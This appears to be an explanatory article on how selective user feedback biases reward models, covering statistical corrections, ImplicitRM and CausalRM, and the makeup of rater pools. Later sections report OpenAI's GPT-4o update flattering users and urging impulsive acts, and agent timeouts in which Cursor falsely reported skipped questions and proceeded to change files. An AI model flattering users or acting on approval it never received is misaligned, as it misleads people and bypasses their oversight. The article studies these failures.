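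A chat developer might assume that dissatisfied users respond at least as often as satisfied ones, but no more than five times as often. Satisfaction must then be between 27% and 65%. In the log split by topic, coding had 20 good and 20 bad ratings, and writing had 10 good and 60 bad. If the limits hold within each topic, satisfaction is between 50% and 83% for coding and between 14% and 45% for writing. The developer can conclude that coding satisfies more users without knowing either figure exactly. The same conclusion would follow from any limit below six times, but at ten times the two ranges would overlap. The assumption could also be wrong because satisfied users respond more often, as with the Yahoo! listeners, who mostly rated songs they liked.

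### Asking a sample of the silent users

The developer can ask some of the silent users what they think instead of guessing. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz described a method for doing this, which is to draw a random sample of the people who didn't reply and concentrate on getting answers from them. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, note that survey organisations have used the method ever since. The US Census Bureau used it in the American Community Survey, according to NORC, a survey research organisation. The bureau mailed questionnaires, telephoned households that had not returned them, then drew a subsample of those that still hadn't answered.

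Of the 890 silent users, 570 were satisfied. A random tenth of the silent users is 89 people, of whom about 57 would be satisfied. If all 89 reply, each represents ten silent users, so the developer estimates that about 570 of the silent users were satisfied. Adding the 30 who gave good ratings makes 600, or 60% of all users. The margin of error is about eight points, but unlike the bias in the log, it shrinks as the sample grows.

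Many of the 89 may ignore the second request too. If half of the satisfied and half of the dissatisfied people reply, the estimate is still about 60%. But suppose 23 of the 57 satisfied people reply, and 22 of the 32 dissatisfied ones. Then 51% of those who reply are satisfied, and the developer's estimate for the whole service drops to 48%. That is much closer to the true figure than 27%, but it is still too low because dissatisfied people were again more likely to reply.

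Worst-case bounds also help here. With 44 of the 89 still silent, between 23 and 67 of the sample were satisfied, so satisfaction across the service is between 26% and 70%, before allowing for sampling error. This range is half as wide as the original, and it requires no assumption about who replies. Because the sample is small, the developer can afford to offer each person a payment or a phone call, which would be too expensive for all 890.

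### Weighting the ratings

A complete follow-up would also let the developer estimate response propensities of 5% for satisfied users (30 of 600 rated their reply) and 20% for dissatisfied users (80 of 400). *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects the log by weighting each rating by one divided by the rater's propensity, so a good rating stands for 20 users and a bad one for 5. The 30 good ratings then represent 600 users and the 80 bad ones represent 400, so an estimated 60% of users were satisfied. The developer can correct a reward model by applying the same weights to the training penalties for good and bad ratings.

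The result depends on having the right propensities. A developer who believed that satisfied users respond 10% of the time would count each good rating as only 10 users and get 43%. Large weights also magnify chance variation, because a few extra good ratings would add dozens of satisfied users to the estimate.

Without a follow-up, developers usually try to estimate how likely each user is to respond from recorded features such as topic, length or time of day. This can't work if users' answers affect whether they respond. To calculate how often satisfied users respond, the developer would need to know how many users are satisfied, including the silent ones, which is what they are trying to find out. From the log, they can see only that 8% of coding users and 14% of writing users responded. Weighting by those rates gives an estimate of 32%, which removes about 5 points of a 33-point error.

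Dominitz and Manski argue that if poll analysts know nothing about how nonrespondents would answer, knowing respondents' age, race or education doesn't narrow the worst-case range at all. Analysts who weight by such details get a precise figure only by assuming that respondents and nonrespondents in each group have the same views.

### Doubly robust estimates

An alternative to weighting is *imputation*, which predicts the missing answers from recorded features. A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two, and is correct if either the propensities or the predictions are right. It averages the following quantity over all users:

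m + (R/π) × (y − m)

Here m is the predicted answer, π is the estimated propensity, y is the actual answer, and R is 1 for people who responded and 0 for everyone else. The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the answers of people who responded.

This works well when responding depends only on the topic. In the earlier example, 4% of coding users and 18% of writing users responded, and coding received 16 good and 4 bad ratings. Suppose the prediction model gives every reply a 50% chance of satisfying the user, so it predicts 250 satisfied coding users out of 500. Each good rating is 0.5 above the prediction and each bad one is 0.5 below, which gives a net error of 6 among those who responded. Dividing by 0.04 gives a correction of 150, which raises the total to 400. For writing, with 36 good and 54 bad ratings, the correction is −50 and the total is 200. Both totals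 are correct. If the developer had instead used the right predictions, 80% and 40%, the errors would have cancelled out, and wrong propensities would not have changed the totals.

Having two models protects against a mistake in one of them, but both fail when satisfaction itself affects who responds, because both assume that it doesn't. The developer fits the predictions to the ratings in the log, so they are 50% for coding and 14% for writing. These predictions exactly match the rates among the people who responded, so the corrections are zero and the estimate is again 32%.

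### Selection models and instruments

Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, allows the answer to be related to responding. It has one equation for the answer a person would give and another for whether they respond, and the unexplained parts of the two can be correlated. In its simplest form:

average recorded answer = true average + ρ × σ × λ

As in Meng's formula, σ measures how much answers vary, but here ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations. If those parts follow a normal distribution, λ depends only on the response rate. It is 1.71 when 11% of people respond and 1.16 when 30% do. When fewer people respond, those who do are a more unusual group, so the error is larger.

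To estimate the correlation, the developer needs to see how the answers change when the response rate changes for a reason unrelated to the answers. Suppose users score replies out of ten, and a randomly chosen half see a more prominent prompt to respond. Without it, 11% respond and the average score is 5.63. With it, 30% respond and the average is 6.07. The score rose by 0.44 as λ fell by 0.55, so ρ × σ is −0.8. Since λ is 1.71 at the 11% response rate, the true average is 5.63 + 0.8 × 1.71, or 7.0.

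The prompt is an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether people respond but not what they think. Without one, the model relies entirely on the assumed shape of the distributions to separate what people think from whether they respond. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) cites Peress (2010) on how poorly such models perform without an instrument.

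Pollsters can create an instrument by choosing at random who gets extra encouragement to respond. In 2022, for example, the *New York Times*/Siena poll offered a random group of adults in Wisconsin $30 to respond. Random assignment ensures that the two groups held similar views beforehand. The encouragement must also not change people's answers. A chat prompt that covers the screen, for example, might annoy people into giving lower ratings.

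Bailey's method also requires the instrument to change the odds of responding by the same factor whatever the person's answer. Suppose the chat service shows a prompt to another 1,000 users, and it multiplies everyone's odds of responding by four. Satisfied users now respond 17.4% of the time and dissatisfied users 50%, producing 104 good ratings and 200 bad ones. The share of good ratings rises from 27% to 34%, although both groups of 1,000 are equally satisfied. The developer can then look for the share of satisfied users at which the prompt changes satisfied and dissatisfied users' odds by the same factor. If 27% were satisfied, the prompt would have multiplied satisfied users' odds by about 5 and dissatisfied users' odds by about 3. The factors match only if 60% were satisfied, and both are then 4.

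The condition is easy to break without noticing. The bigger buttons in an earlier example doubled both groups' probability of responding, but this multiplied satisfied users' odds by 2.1 and dissatisfied users' odds by 2.7. The share of good ratings stayed at 27%, so someone using Bailey's method would wrongly conclude that satisfaction has no effect on responding and that 27% is the true figure. A prompt asking "Did something go wrong?" would probably break the condition more severely, because it invites complaints.

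Developers can partly check for this by testing several prompts. If the prompts lead to different estimates, at least one breaks a condition, though matching estimates don't prove that all the prompts are sound.

Bailey used a random instrument in a 2019 survey of US adults. The resulting estimate of Trump's support in the Midwest was 10 points higher than the one from conventional weighting, and the results suggested that the weighted sample overstated turnout. Bailey's book *Polling at a Crossroads* (2024) reports that Democrats who responded were much more liberal on race than those who didn't. The pattern was especially strong among White Democrats and absent among non-White Democrats, so one correction for the whole party would have been wrong for both groups. Nobody knows the nonrespondents' real opinions, so these differences could come from nonresponse or from a faulty instrument.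 Bailey recommends being open about the assumptions behind each set of estimates.

### Later behaviour as a clue

Developers can also use what users do next, which is easier to collect. This behavior can serve as a *shadow variable*, meaning one that is related to the answer but, once the answer is known, unrelated to whether the person responded. Suppose that 3 of the 30 users who gave good ratings later asked the same question again (10%), as did 40 of the 80 who gave bad ones (50%). Across all 1,000 users, 260 asked again (26%). If silent users ask again at the same rates as equally satisfied users who gave ratings, then 60% of all users must be satisfied, since 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%.

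Two recent methods use this idea in systems that learn from rewards. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (2024) gives conditions under which an intermediate result can reveal the average of outcomes that are missing because of their own value. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses the situation that follows each action and tests the approach on simulated data and hospital records.

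The assumption is questionable for a chat service, because dissatisfied users who don't bother to press a button may not bother to ask again either. If only 30% of them did, 196 of the 1,000 users would ask again, and the developer would overestimate satisfaction at 76%.

### ImplicitRM

Some methods train a reward model on behaviour alone, without asking for ratings. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented one called ImplicitRM at the machine-learning conference ICML. They use copying as their main example of behaviour that reveals a preference. A copied reply probably pleased the user, but an uncopied one may have pleased them too. They write this as:

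copy = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the reply. Action is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on it. A copy appears in the log only if both are 1, which divides users into four groups:

| Group | Likes the reply | Disposed to act | Example | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | Yes | Yes | Copies a correct list of the planets | Copy |
| Negative-active | No | Yes | Sees that the list omits Earth and leaves it | No copy |
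| Positive-passive | Yes | No | Finds a breathing exercise helpful and closes the chat | No copy |
| Negative-passive | No | No | Feels worse after being told to work harder, and closes the chat | No copy |

Two small neural networks sit on top of a language model whose own settings stay fixed. One predicts the chance that a user likes a given reply, and the other predicts the chance of action. Each round of training has three steps:

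1. Both networks make a prediction for every reply in a batch.
2. The method uses these predictions to calculate how likely each case is to belong to each group. Every copied reply is positive-active, and each uncopied one is divided among the other three groups.
3. The method treats these probabilities as fixed labels and adjusts both networks to match them. It then starts again with new predictions.

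For example, suppose the networks predict a 60% chance that the user likes a reply and a 5% chance that the user acts. The chance that the user does not copy the reply is then 97%. If the user does not copy it, the chance that they are positive-passive is 0.6 × 0.95 ÷ 0.97, or 58.8%. The chance is 39.2% for negative-passive and 2.1% for negative-active. The preference network therefore learns from the uncopied reply as if it had a 58.8% chance of being liked.

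To test the method, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings, divided the ratings into good and bad, and hid most of this information to imitate a log of copies. They compared each reward model's predictions with the original labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The naive method treats every uncopied reply as disliked.

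| Dataset | Naive method | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three, although some rival methods had smaller average errors on the first two. Its advantage over the naive method was largest when few of the liked replies appeared as copies. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two language models to be safer. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, one of these models gave safe replies 92.6% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, 90.6% with the best rival method and 83.8% with the naive method, as judged by another language model.

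### Can copies separate liking from acting?

These results don't show that the method would work on a real log. Suppose users copy 30 of 1,000 replies. This fits 60% satisfaction if satisfied users copy 5% of the time, but it also fits 6% satisfaction if they copy 50% of the time. The training loop can't distinguish between the two. If the networks start by predicting 60% and 5%, the 30 copied replies count as fully liked and the 970 uncopied ones as 58.8% liked, which averages to 60%. If they start at 6% and 50%, each uncopied reply counts as 3.1% liked, and the average is 6%. In both cases the new labels match the old predictions, so training doesn't change the networks.

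The two networks could even swap roles, because they have the same design and are interchangeable in the formulas. 5% satisfaction with a 60% chance of copying therefore fits just as well. Copy rates vary between kinds of reply, but each is still the product of two unknown numbers. The networks' design may favour one way of dividing that product, but this would not be evidence about the users.

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one a developer would use if every user's preference were known. The proof assumes the group probabilities are correct. To calculate them correctly, the developer would need to know how many users like each kind of reply, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

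The method also assumes that preference and action are independent once the content of the reply is known. This assumption matters if a developer tries to settle the question with data from elsewhere. In the chat example, assuming that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to act again gives the wrong figure of 27%.

The method is meant to handle cases where people copy facts but rarely copy words of comfort. The simulated logs left out that difference, which is the hardest part of the problem. Wang and colleagues made users certain to act on replies they liked, then hid or revealed those replies at random until the desired share appeared as copies. Every liked reply was therefore equally likely to appear as a copy, whatever it said. A better test would compare the method's predictions with a follow-up sample of real users who had copied nothing.

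Copying may also be a poor sign of approval, since a user may copy faulty code to look up the error. Wang and colleagues list such noise as a limitation.

### CausalRM

A related method, *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), trains reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes, and corrects for two problems. The first is noise, which is feedback that doesn't match the person's preference. CausalRM models how these errors arise and adjusts the training penalty to cancel their average effect. For instance, if 5% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users press the wrong button, a log with 60% good ratings implies that about 61% of those who responded were satisfied. The correction depends on knowing the error rate.

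The second problem is that people are more likely to give feedback on replies they feel strongly about. CausalRM weights each case by the inverse of its propensity. If the estimated propensity depends only on the reply's content, a delighted user and an indifferent one receive the same weight for the same reply, even though the delighted user is more likely to respond. In the chat example, weighting by topic had this problem and reached only 32%. To weight good and bad ratings differently, the developer would need the 5% and 20% from another source.

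The researchers report improvements of 49.2% on the safety test WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These gains are weak evidence that the method corrects for nonresponse, because a language model can become safer even if the estimated propensities don't match those of real users.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer can combine several of these methods, for example by using a small follow-up sample to check a cheaper correction.

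| Remedy | Main assumption | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Recorded ratings are accurate | Almost none | The range is too wide to support a decision |
| Narrower bounds | Silent users differ from raters only within stated limits | Judgment about the limits | A follow-up estimate falls outside the range |
| Follow-up sample | People who answer the follow-up represent the whole sample | Time, payments and some annoyance | Many people stay silent again |
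| Propensity weighting | Propensities are correct; if estimated from recorded features, those features explain who responds | Low, but large weights make estimates noisy | The estimate changes as the developer adds features |
| Doubly robust estimate | Recorded features explain who responds, and one of two models is right | Two models to build | The estimate disagrees with a follow-up sample |
| Selection model with a random prompt | The prompt doesn't change answers, and affects responding in the way the model assumes | Extra prompts or payments | Different prompts give different estimates |
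| Shadow variable | Silent users behave like raters who hold the same opinion | Tracking later behaviour | Different behaviours give different estimates |
| ImplicitRM | The model can separate liking a reply from acting on it | Low, since users do nothing extra | Different starting points fit equally well but give different scores |
| CausalRM | Error rates and propensities are correct | Low, plus the cost of measuring errors | Scores change greatly with small changes in the propensities |

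## Whose values does a model learn when only some people respond?

Weights and follow-up samples can correct for users who saw a request and ignored it, but developers also lose responses at other points. Some people never sign up to rate answers, some raters quit early, and filters remove part of what the rest submit. At each point, the people whose responses remain may want different things from a model than those whose responses are lost.

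### Who signs up

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets of human preferences, including HH, an early Anthropic dataset, and Community Alignment, which the researchers collected at Meta.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% |
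| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% |

A model trained on HH learns the preferences of a small group of people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to include a wider range of people in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and set quotas by region because its workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people. Community Alignment covers the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

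The choice of raters affects which model looks best. When Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by participants' ratings, one model placed seven positions lower among people in Asia than overall, and another placed seven higher among people in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

Most researchers publish less about their raters. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract such details from 1,603 papers on language processing, covering 2,667 rating tasks. The papers explained how raters were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but gave their language proficiency for only 24.0% and often omitted their backgrounds. The researchers may have checked these without reporting them. The public knows even less about the raters for commercial models, and Lambert lists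 who supplies the preference data as an open question.

Product feedback comes only from people who use the product. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, 2025), about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early adopters were disproportionately male, although the gap has since narrowed a great deal.

### Who stays

A few people often do much of the rating. For *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, 170 people contributed an average of 114 labels each, but the median was 27.5. About 65% of them had a degree, and fewer people completed the later tasks.

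People who keep responding may differ from those who stop. In a survey of chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 81.4% of people who finished every section reported daily use, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of the people who stopped had rated it.

People's judgments can also change as they review more items. Reviewers for *WarBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, accepted or rejected each item. The six who reviewed at least 40 items rejected a smaller share than other reviewers did, so the late reviews came from more lenient people. Each of the six also became more lenient after the twentieth item. A developer who saw only the falling rejection rate could not tell these two effects apart.

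Users of a product can leave because they dislike it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Those who stopped using it tended to have written more negative messages in the preceding weeks. People stop using tools for many reasons, and the correlation was weak (0.15), but it suggests that later feedback came from a somewhat more satisfied group.

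### Which requests people answer

The same developers pressed a thumbs button on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. This figure leaves out occasional users, because the researchers sampled only people who had made more than ten requests.

People also reveal opinions in what they type next, and these are mostly complaints. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classed 82% as neutral and 17% as negative. Praise made up only 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which notes that satisfied users often end the conversation. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) asked people to write down their reaction to each reply. On every topic, between 69% and 76% of the reactions were explicit approval. The participants knew that someone would evaluate their notes, which may have made them more generous,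 but the difference is large enough to suggest that users approve of many replies without saying so.

How much feedback researchers find depends on what they count. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every message in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in at least 80% of follow-up messages at every stage. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, so someone who asked for labels on a chart would count as dissatisfied even if they were pleased with the chart.

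They also found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read some of these exchanges and saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would teach the model to comply with such requests, without any input from the many users who never make them.

### Which answers developers discard

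Developers often remove raters whose answers look unusual because they assume these raters are clicking carelessly. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the careless raters. These were 19 of the 123 people judging harmful language in one dataset and 40 of the 207 people answering a survey about online work in the other.

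The filters often removed people who simply disagreed with the majority. On the survey, no filter ever classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two of the three filters helped slightly when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%, because removing more moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average.

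The filters failed partly because they rely on careless people answering at random. Most careless raters gave answers like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who clicks "safe" every time will agree with the majority whenever most replies are safe, while a careful rater with unusual views will not. Filtering for consistency can have a similar effect, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' simulations, where 18.6% of harm labels changed.

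Majority voting discards minority opinions even when no rater is removed. If two of five raters belong to a group that a joke insults, and only they find it offensive, the recorded label is "not offensive". *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that the usual measures of data quality encourage this, because a dataset scores better when its raters agree. HH and PRISM have only one rater per prompt, so developers can't tell how many others would have disagreed.

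### How a quarter of the votes can disappear

Selective response does more harm once a developer trains a model on the votes. Suppose 2,000 people tell a chatbot that they are grieving. Half would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and half a secular one, but nothing in their messages shows which. The chatbot shows everyone one reply of each kind and asks which is better. If 10% of the religious group and 30% of the secular group respond, the log contains 100 votes for the religious reply and 300 for the secular one, so the secular reply gets 75% of the votes even though the users were evenly split.

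Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these votes put the secular reply ln(3), or 1.10 points, ahead. Training then pushes the main model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it started. When training has gone as far as the penalty allows, the balance of replies is:

secular ÷ religious = starting ratio × exp(score gap ÷ w)

Here w is the weight of the penalty, and a smaller w means the developer pushes harder for a high score. If the model starts by writing both kinds equally often, it ends up writing this share of secular replies:

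| Penalty weight w | Votes split 75:25 | Votes split 60:40 | Votes split 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 98.8% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% | 98.3% | 50% |

With a weight of 0.25, religious users get the reply they want about one time in eighty. If everyone had voted, the scores would have been equal and the model would have kept writing both kinds of reply. The difference in response rates is enough to make the model's behaviour almost uniform.

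But the 60:40 column would look the same if everyone had voted and 60% preferred secular replies. Training a model for the highest average score can leave a minority's preferences out of its replies even when the developer has counted that minority correctly.

Some systems instead generate several replies and send the user the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. If the model writes eight replies and each is equally likely to be religious or secular, at least one will be secular 99.6% of the time, and the user will get a secular reply. A 51:49 majority would have the same effect as a 75:25 majority, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

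### How training changes the next round

Developers usually take the replies for the next round of comparisons from the model they have just trained. At first, half of the pairs of replies to a grieving user would include one secular and one religious reply. Once 98.8% of replies are secular, only 2.4% of pairs would. Even if religious users then began to respond as often as everyone else, most of them would be choosing between two secular replies.

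Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a similar lack of choice in real models. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries and offered them replies written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Nearly all the replies that 21 language models wrote in English leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and the models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

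They then tested whether a model could learn each set of values from PRISM's prompts. They used a language model to simulate a rater who consistently preferred, for example, traditional replies. With PRISM's original replies, the retrained models expressed those values hardly more than before. With the more varied replies, they beat the original models at this in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The simulated rater was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the replies. Recruiting more religious raters would therefore not help much if none of the replies expressed religious values.

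People who dislike the new model may also leave. If half of the religious users in the example left, the share of remaining users who get the reply they want would rise from 50% to 66%, even though no reply had improved.

Improving a model can change who gives feedback in other ways. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations with thumbs ratings from late 2024 to late 2025. Among these, conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions became more common over the period. One possible reason is that newer models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complained about them and emotional conversations made up more of the sample, even if they were no more common overall. The data could not show whether this had happened.

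### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update flattered people, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, then withdrew the update.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to the new reward based on thumbs ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

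User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had run an A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

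Two explanations could account for flattery scoring well. Suppose 1,000 people get a flattering reply and 1,000 a frank one:

- *Selective response.* Each reply pleases 600 people. Dissatisfied people press a button 10% of the time in both groups, as do people pleased by flattery, but people pleased by frankness do so only 5% of the time. Flattery gets 60 thumbs up and 40 down, and frankness gets 30 up and 40 down.
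- *Real approval.* Everyone responds 10% of the time, but flattery pleases 600 people and frankness only 430. Flattery again gets 60 up and 40 down, and frankness gets 43 up and 57 down.

In both cases, the log shows 60% approval for flattery and 43% for frankness. In a survey of a random sample of all users, this difference would disappear if selective response caused it, but remain if people really do prefer flattery.

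OpenAI has not published such a survey. Its A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, but the company did not report the results separately. Usage data include people who never give feedback, so a rise in usage would suggest that the appeal was not limited to those who do.

The Claude study suggests that some of the approval is real. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on the model's advice, often with signs of regret. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations. But someone who doesn't know they have been misled would probably also approve if surveyed.

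Flattery in GPT-4o may therefore have seemed more popular than it was because only some users responded, but correcting for this would probably not have prevented the problem. OpenAI would also have needed to ask users for feedback after they had seen the results of the advice, or to give more weight to signals other than approval.

### What to do about people who don't respond

One remedy is to weight the votes to match the population, which would restore the even split in the grief example. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar adjustment for voluntary software surveys. But the developer has to know who belongs to which group, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive personal data when it is unnecessary or unsafe. The 100 religious people who voted may also differ from the 900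 who didn't.

Weighting also can't make one answer suit everybody. Among Kirk and colleagues' US participants, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown beside three others. A model that gives every grieving person the same kind of reply will give half of them the wrong one, however accurately the developer has weighted the votes.

Developers could instead represent groups or individuals separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research in which modelling each rater recovered minority views that majority votes had lost. A chatbot could then offer religious comfort to the people who want it. But the group that responds less would have a third as many votes, so the margin of error for its preferences would be about 1.7 times as large. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) raises the concern that such methods may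 poorly serve people who respond less often. For someone who has never responded, the system would have to guess their preferences from those of people who seem similar, which could amount to stereotyping. Personal models could also make flattery worse, because each user who rewards it would get more of it.

Other proposals would have people discuss the question together. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that companies should talk with different sections of the public about what language models are for, and move away from fitting outputs to users' preferences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on its models' default behaviour. A panel can suggest an option it wasn't given, such as asking a grieving person whether faith comforts them before offering religious comfort. But panels have nonresponse too. Organisers can reserve seats for each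 group and pay people to attend, but people who agree to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may still be unusual.

All of these remedies try to include people who did not respond, and some of those people may not want to be included. They may not want to work unpaid for a company, or may object to the product altogether. Kirk and colleagues point out that the people whose feedback makes these models successful don't usually share in the profits. If a developer estimates the views of people who refused and trains on the estimate, their refusal has made no difference. On this argument, the developer should leave their views out and accept that the model reflects only those who took part.

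The model will still affect people who don't respond. They may meet it at work or in a customer-service chat, or receive letters that it wrote. Leaving them out gives respondents more influence over how the model treats non-respondents. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting random groups of participants choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by groups drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but left non-white people worse off, a loss that an average across all users would have hidden.

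The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A person who refuses can reasonably expect a company not to use their conversations or ratings, but their refusal doesn't entitle the company to ignore how its model treats them. The company could honour the refusal and still survey people who agree to answer, to check whether the model serves religious and secular users equally well. Someone who refused might object even to that, because they don't want strangers speaking for them. But the argument from choice applies only to people who actually refused. Most users who don't click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button have made no decision about training, so a developer can't claim to be respecting their wishes by excluding their interests.

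## What should an agent do when a request for approval goes unanswered?

A developer can take months to find out what silent users wanted, but an agent that stops at two in the morning to ask whether it may delete a database table has to do something that night, even if it only waits. Its *timeout rule* determines what happens once a request has gone unanswered for a set time. In 2026, the programming agents Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex surprised users with their timeout behaviour.

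All three cases involve clarifying questions, such as which database a new project should use, rather than permission prompts. Anthropic's developer guide treats the two as separate kinds of request, although both pause the agent until somebody replies. Guessing the answer to a question usually risks some wasted work, while running a command without permission may do permanent damage.

A clarifying question can also be a request for approval. If an agent asks "Should I keep the old customer table or drop it?" and the person answers "drop", they have authorised a deletion.

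### Skips that nobody pressed

In the spring of 2026, a Cursor user left an agent running overnight and found that it had gone ahead without answers to four questions. About 44 seconds after asking them, the agent had received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", which Cursor also sends when someone presses "skip".

The user then had the agent ask eight more sets of questions, in four formats, and left them all unanswered. As *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* records, every one ended in a false skip:

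| Format | Delay in first run | Delay in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions, one choice each | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 39 min |
| Two questions, one choice each | 18 min | 2 h 20 min |
| One long question | 20 min | 2 h 19 min |
| Four questions, several choices each | 3 h 17 min | 2 h 3 min |

The delays varied too much within each format for the format to explain them. The computer going to sleep does not explain the skips either, since two happened while the user was working on it. Another happened while the user was typing answers, which never reached the agent.

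Cursor's staff traced the fault to connections that closed after sitting idle for a long time. The question tool, unlike the tools for reviewing commands and edits, did not detect the closure. The pending question then returned an empty result, which Cursor turned into the message about skipping. A second user reported that the agent then said the user had skipped the questions, chose defaults and changed files while the questions were still on the screen.

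From version 3.10, the question stays open and the agent keeps waiting if the connection drops. The first user had also asked for a separate message for timeouts. Cursor decided against adding one because it had removed what caused the false skips.

A separate message would still have helped with diagnosis. In the thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, staff told the user in June, before version 3.10, that recent builds no longer skipped questions on a timer. The user tested this by leaving one question untouched, half-typing an answer to another, and choosing an option for a third without submitting it. The agent received the skip message all three times. Staff discussed a timer in this thread and a dropped connection in the other, so two different faults may have produced the same message.

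An expired timer also doesn't show whether the user is absent or still thinking. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user reports sometimes getting ten questions at once, some of which needed investigation, and losing the answers already written when time ran out.

### Claude Code's 60 seconds

Anthropic deliberately added a timer to Claude Code 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026. If nobody answered a clarifying question within 60 seconds, the agent carried on without an answer. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) lists new controls for detecting when a user is away. Anthropic left the timer out of its changelog, so users had no warning.

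Thariq, the developer who built the question tool, explained the decision on Hacker News. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and feedback on the timer inside Anthropic had been good. Thariq apologised and said the company should have announced the timer and made it optional. Thariq had not really intended the questions as a safety check, but realised that some people were using them as one.

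Some replies supported each position. One person had left Claude with several hours of work and returned to find it had stopped early on to ask a question. Another valued the questions as a last defence against *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page take over an agent. That person also pointed out that people outside Anthropic are less equipped for long unsupervised runs.

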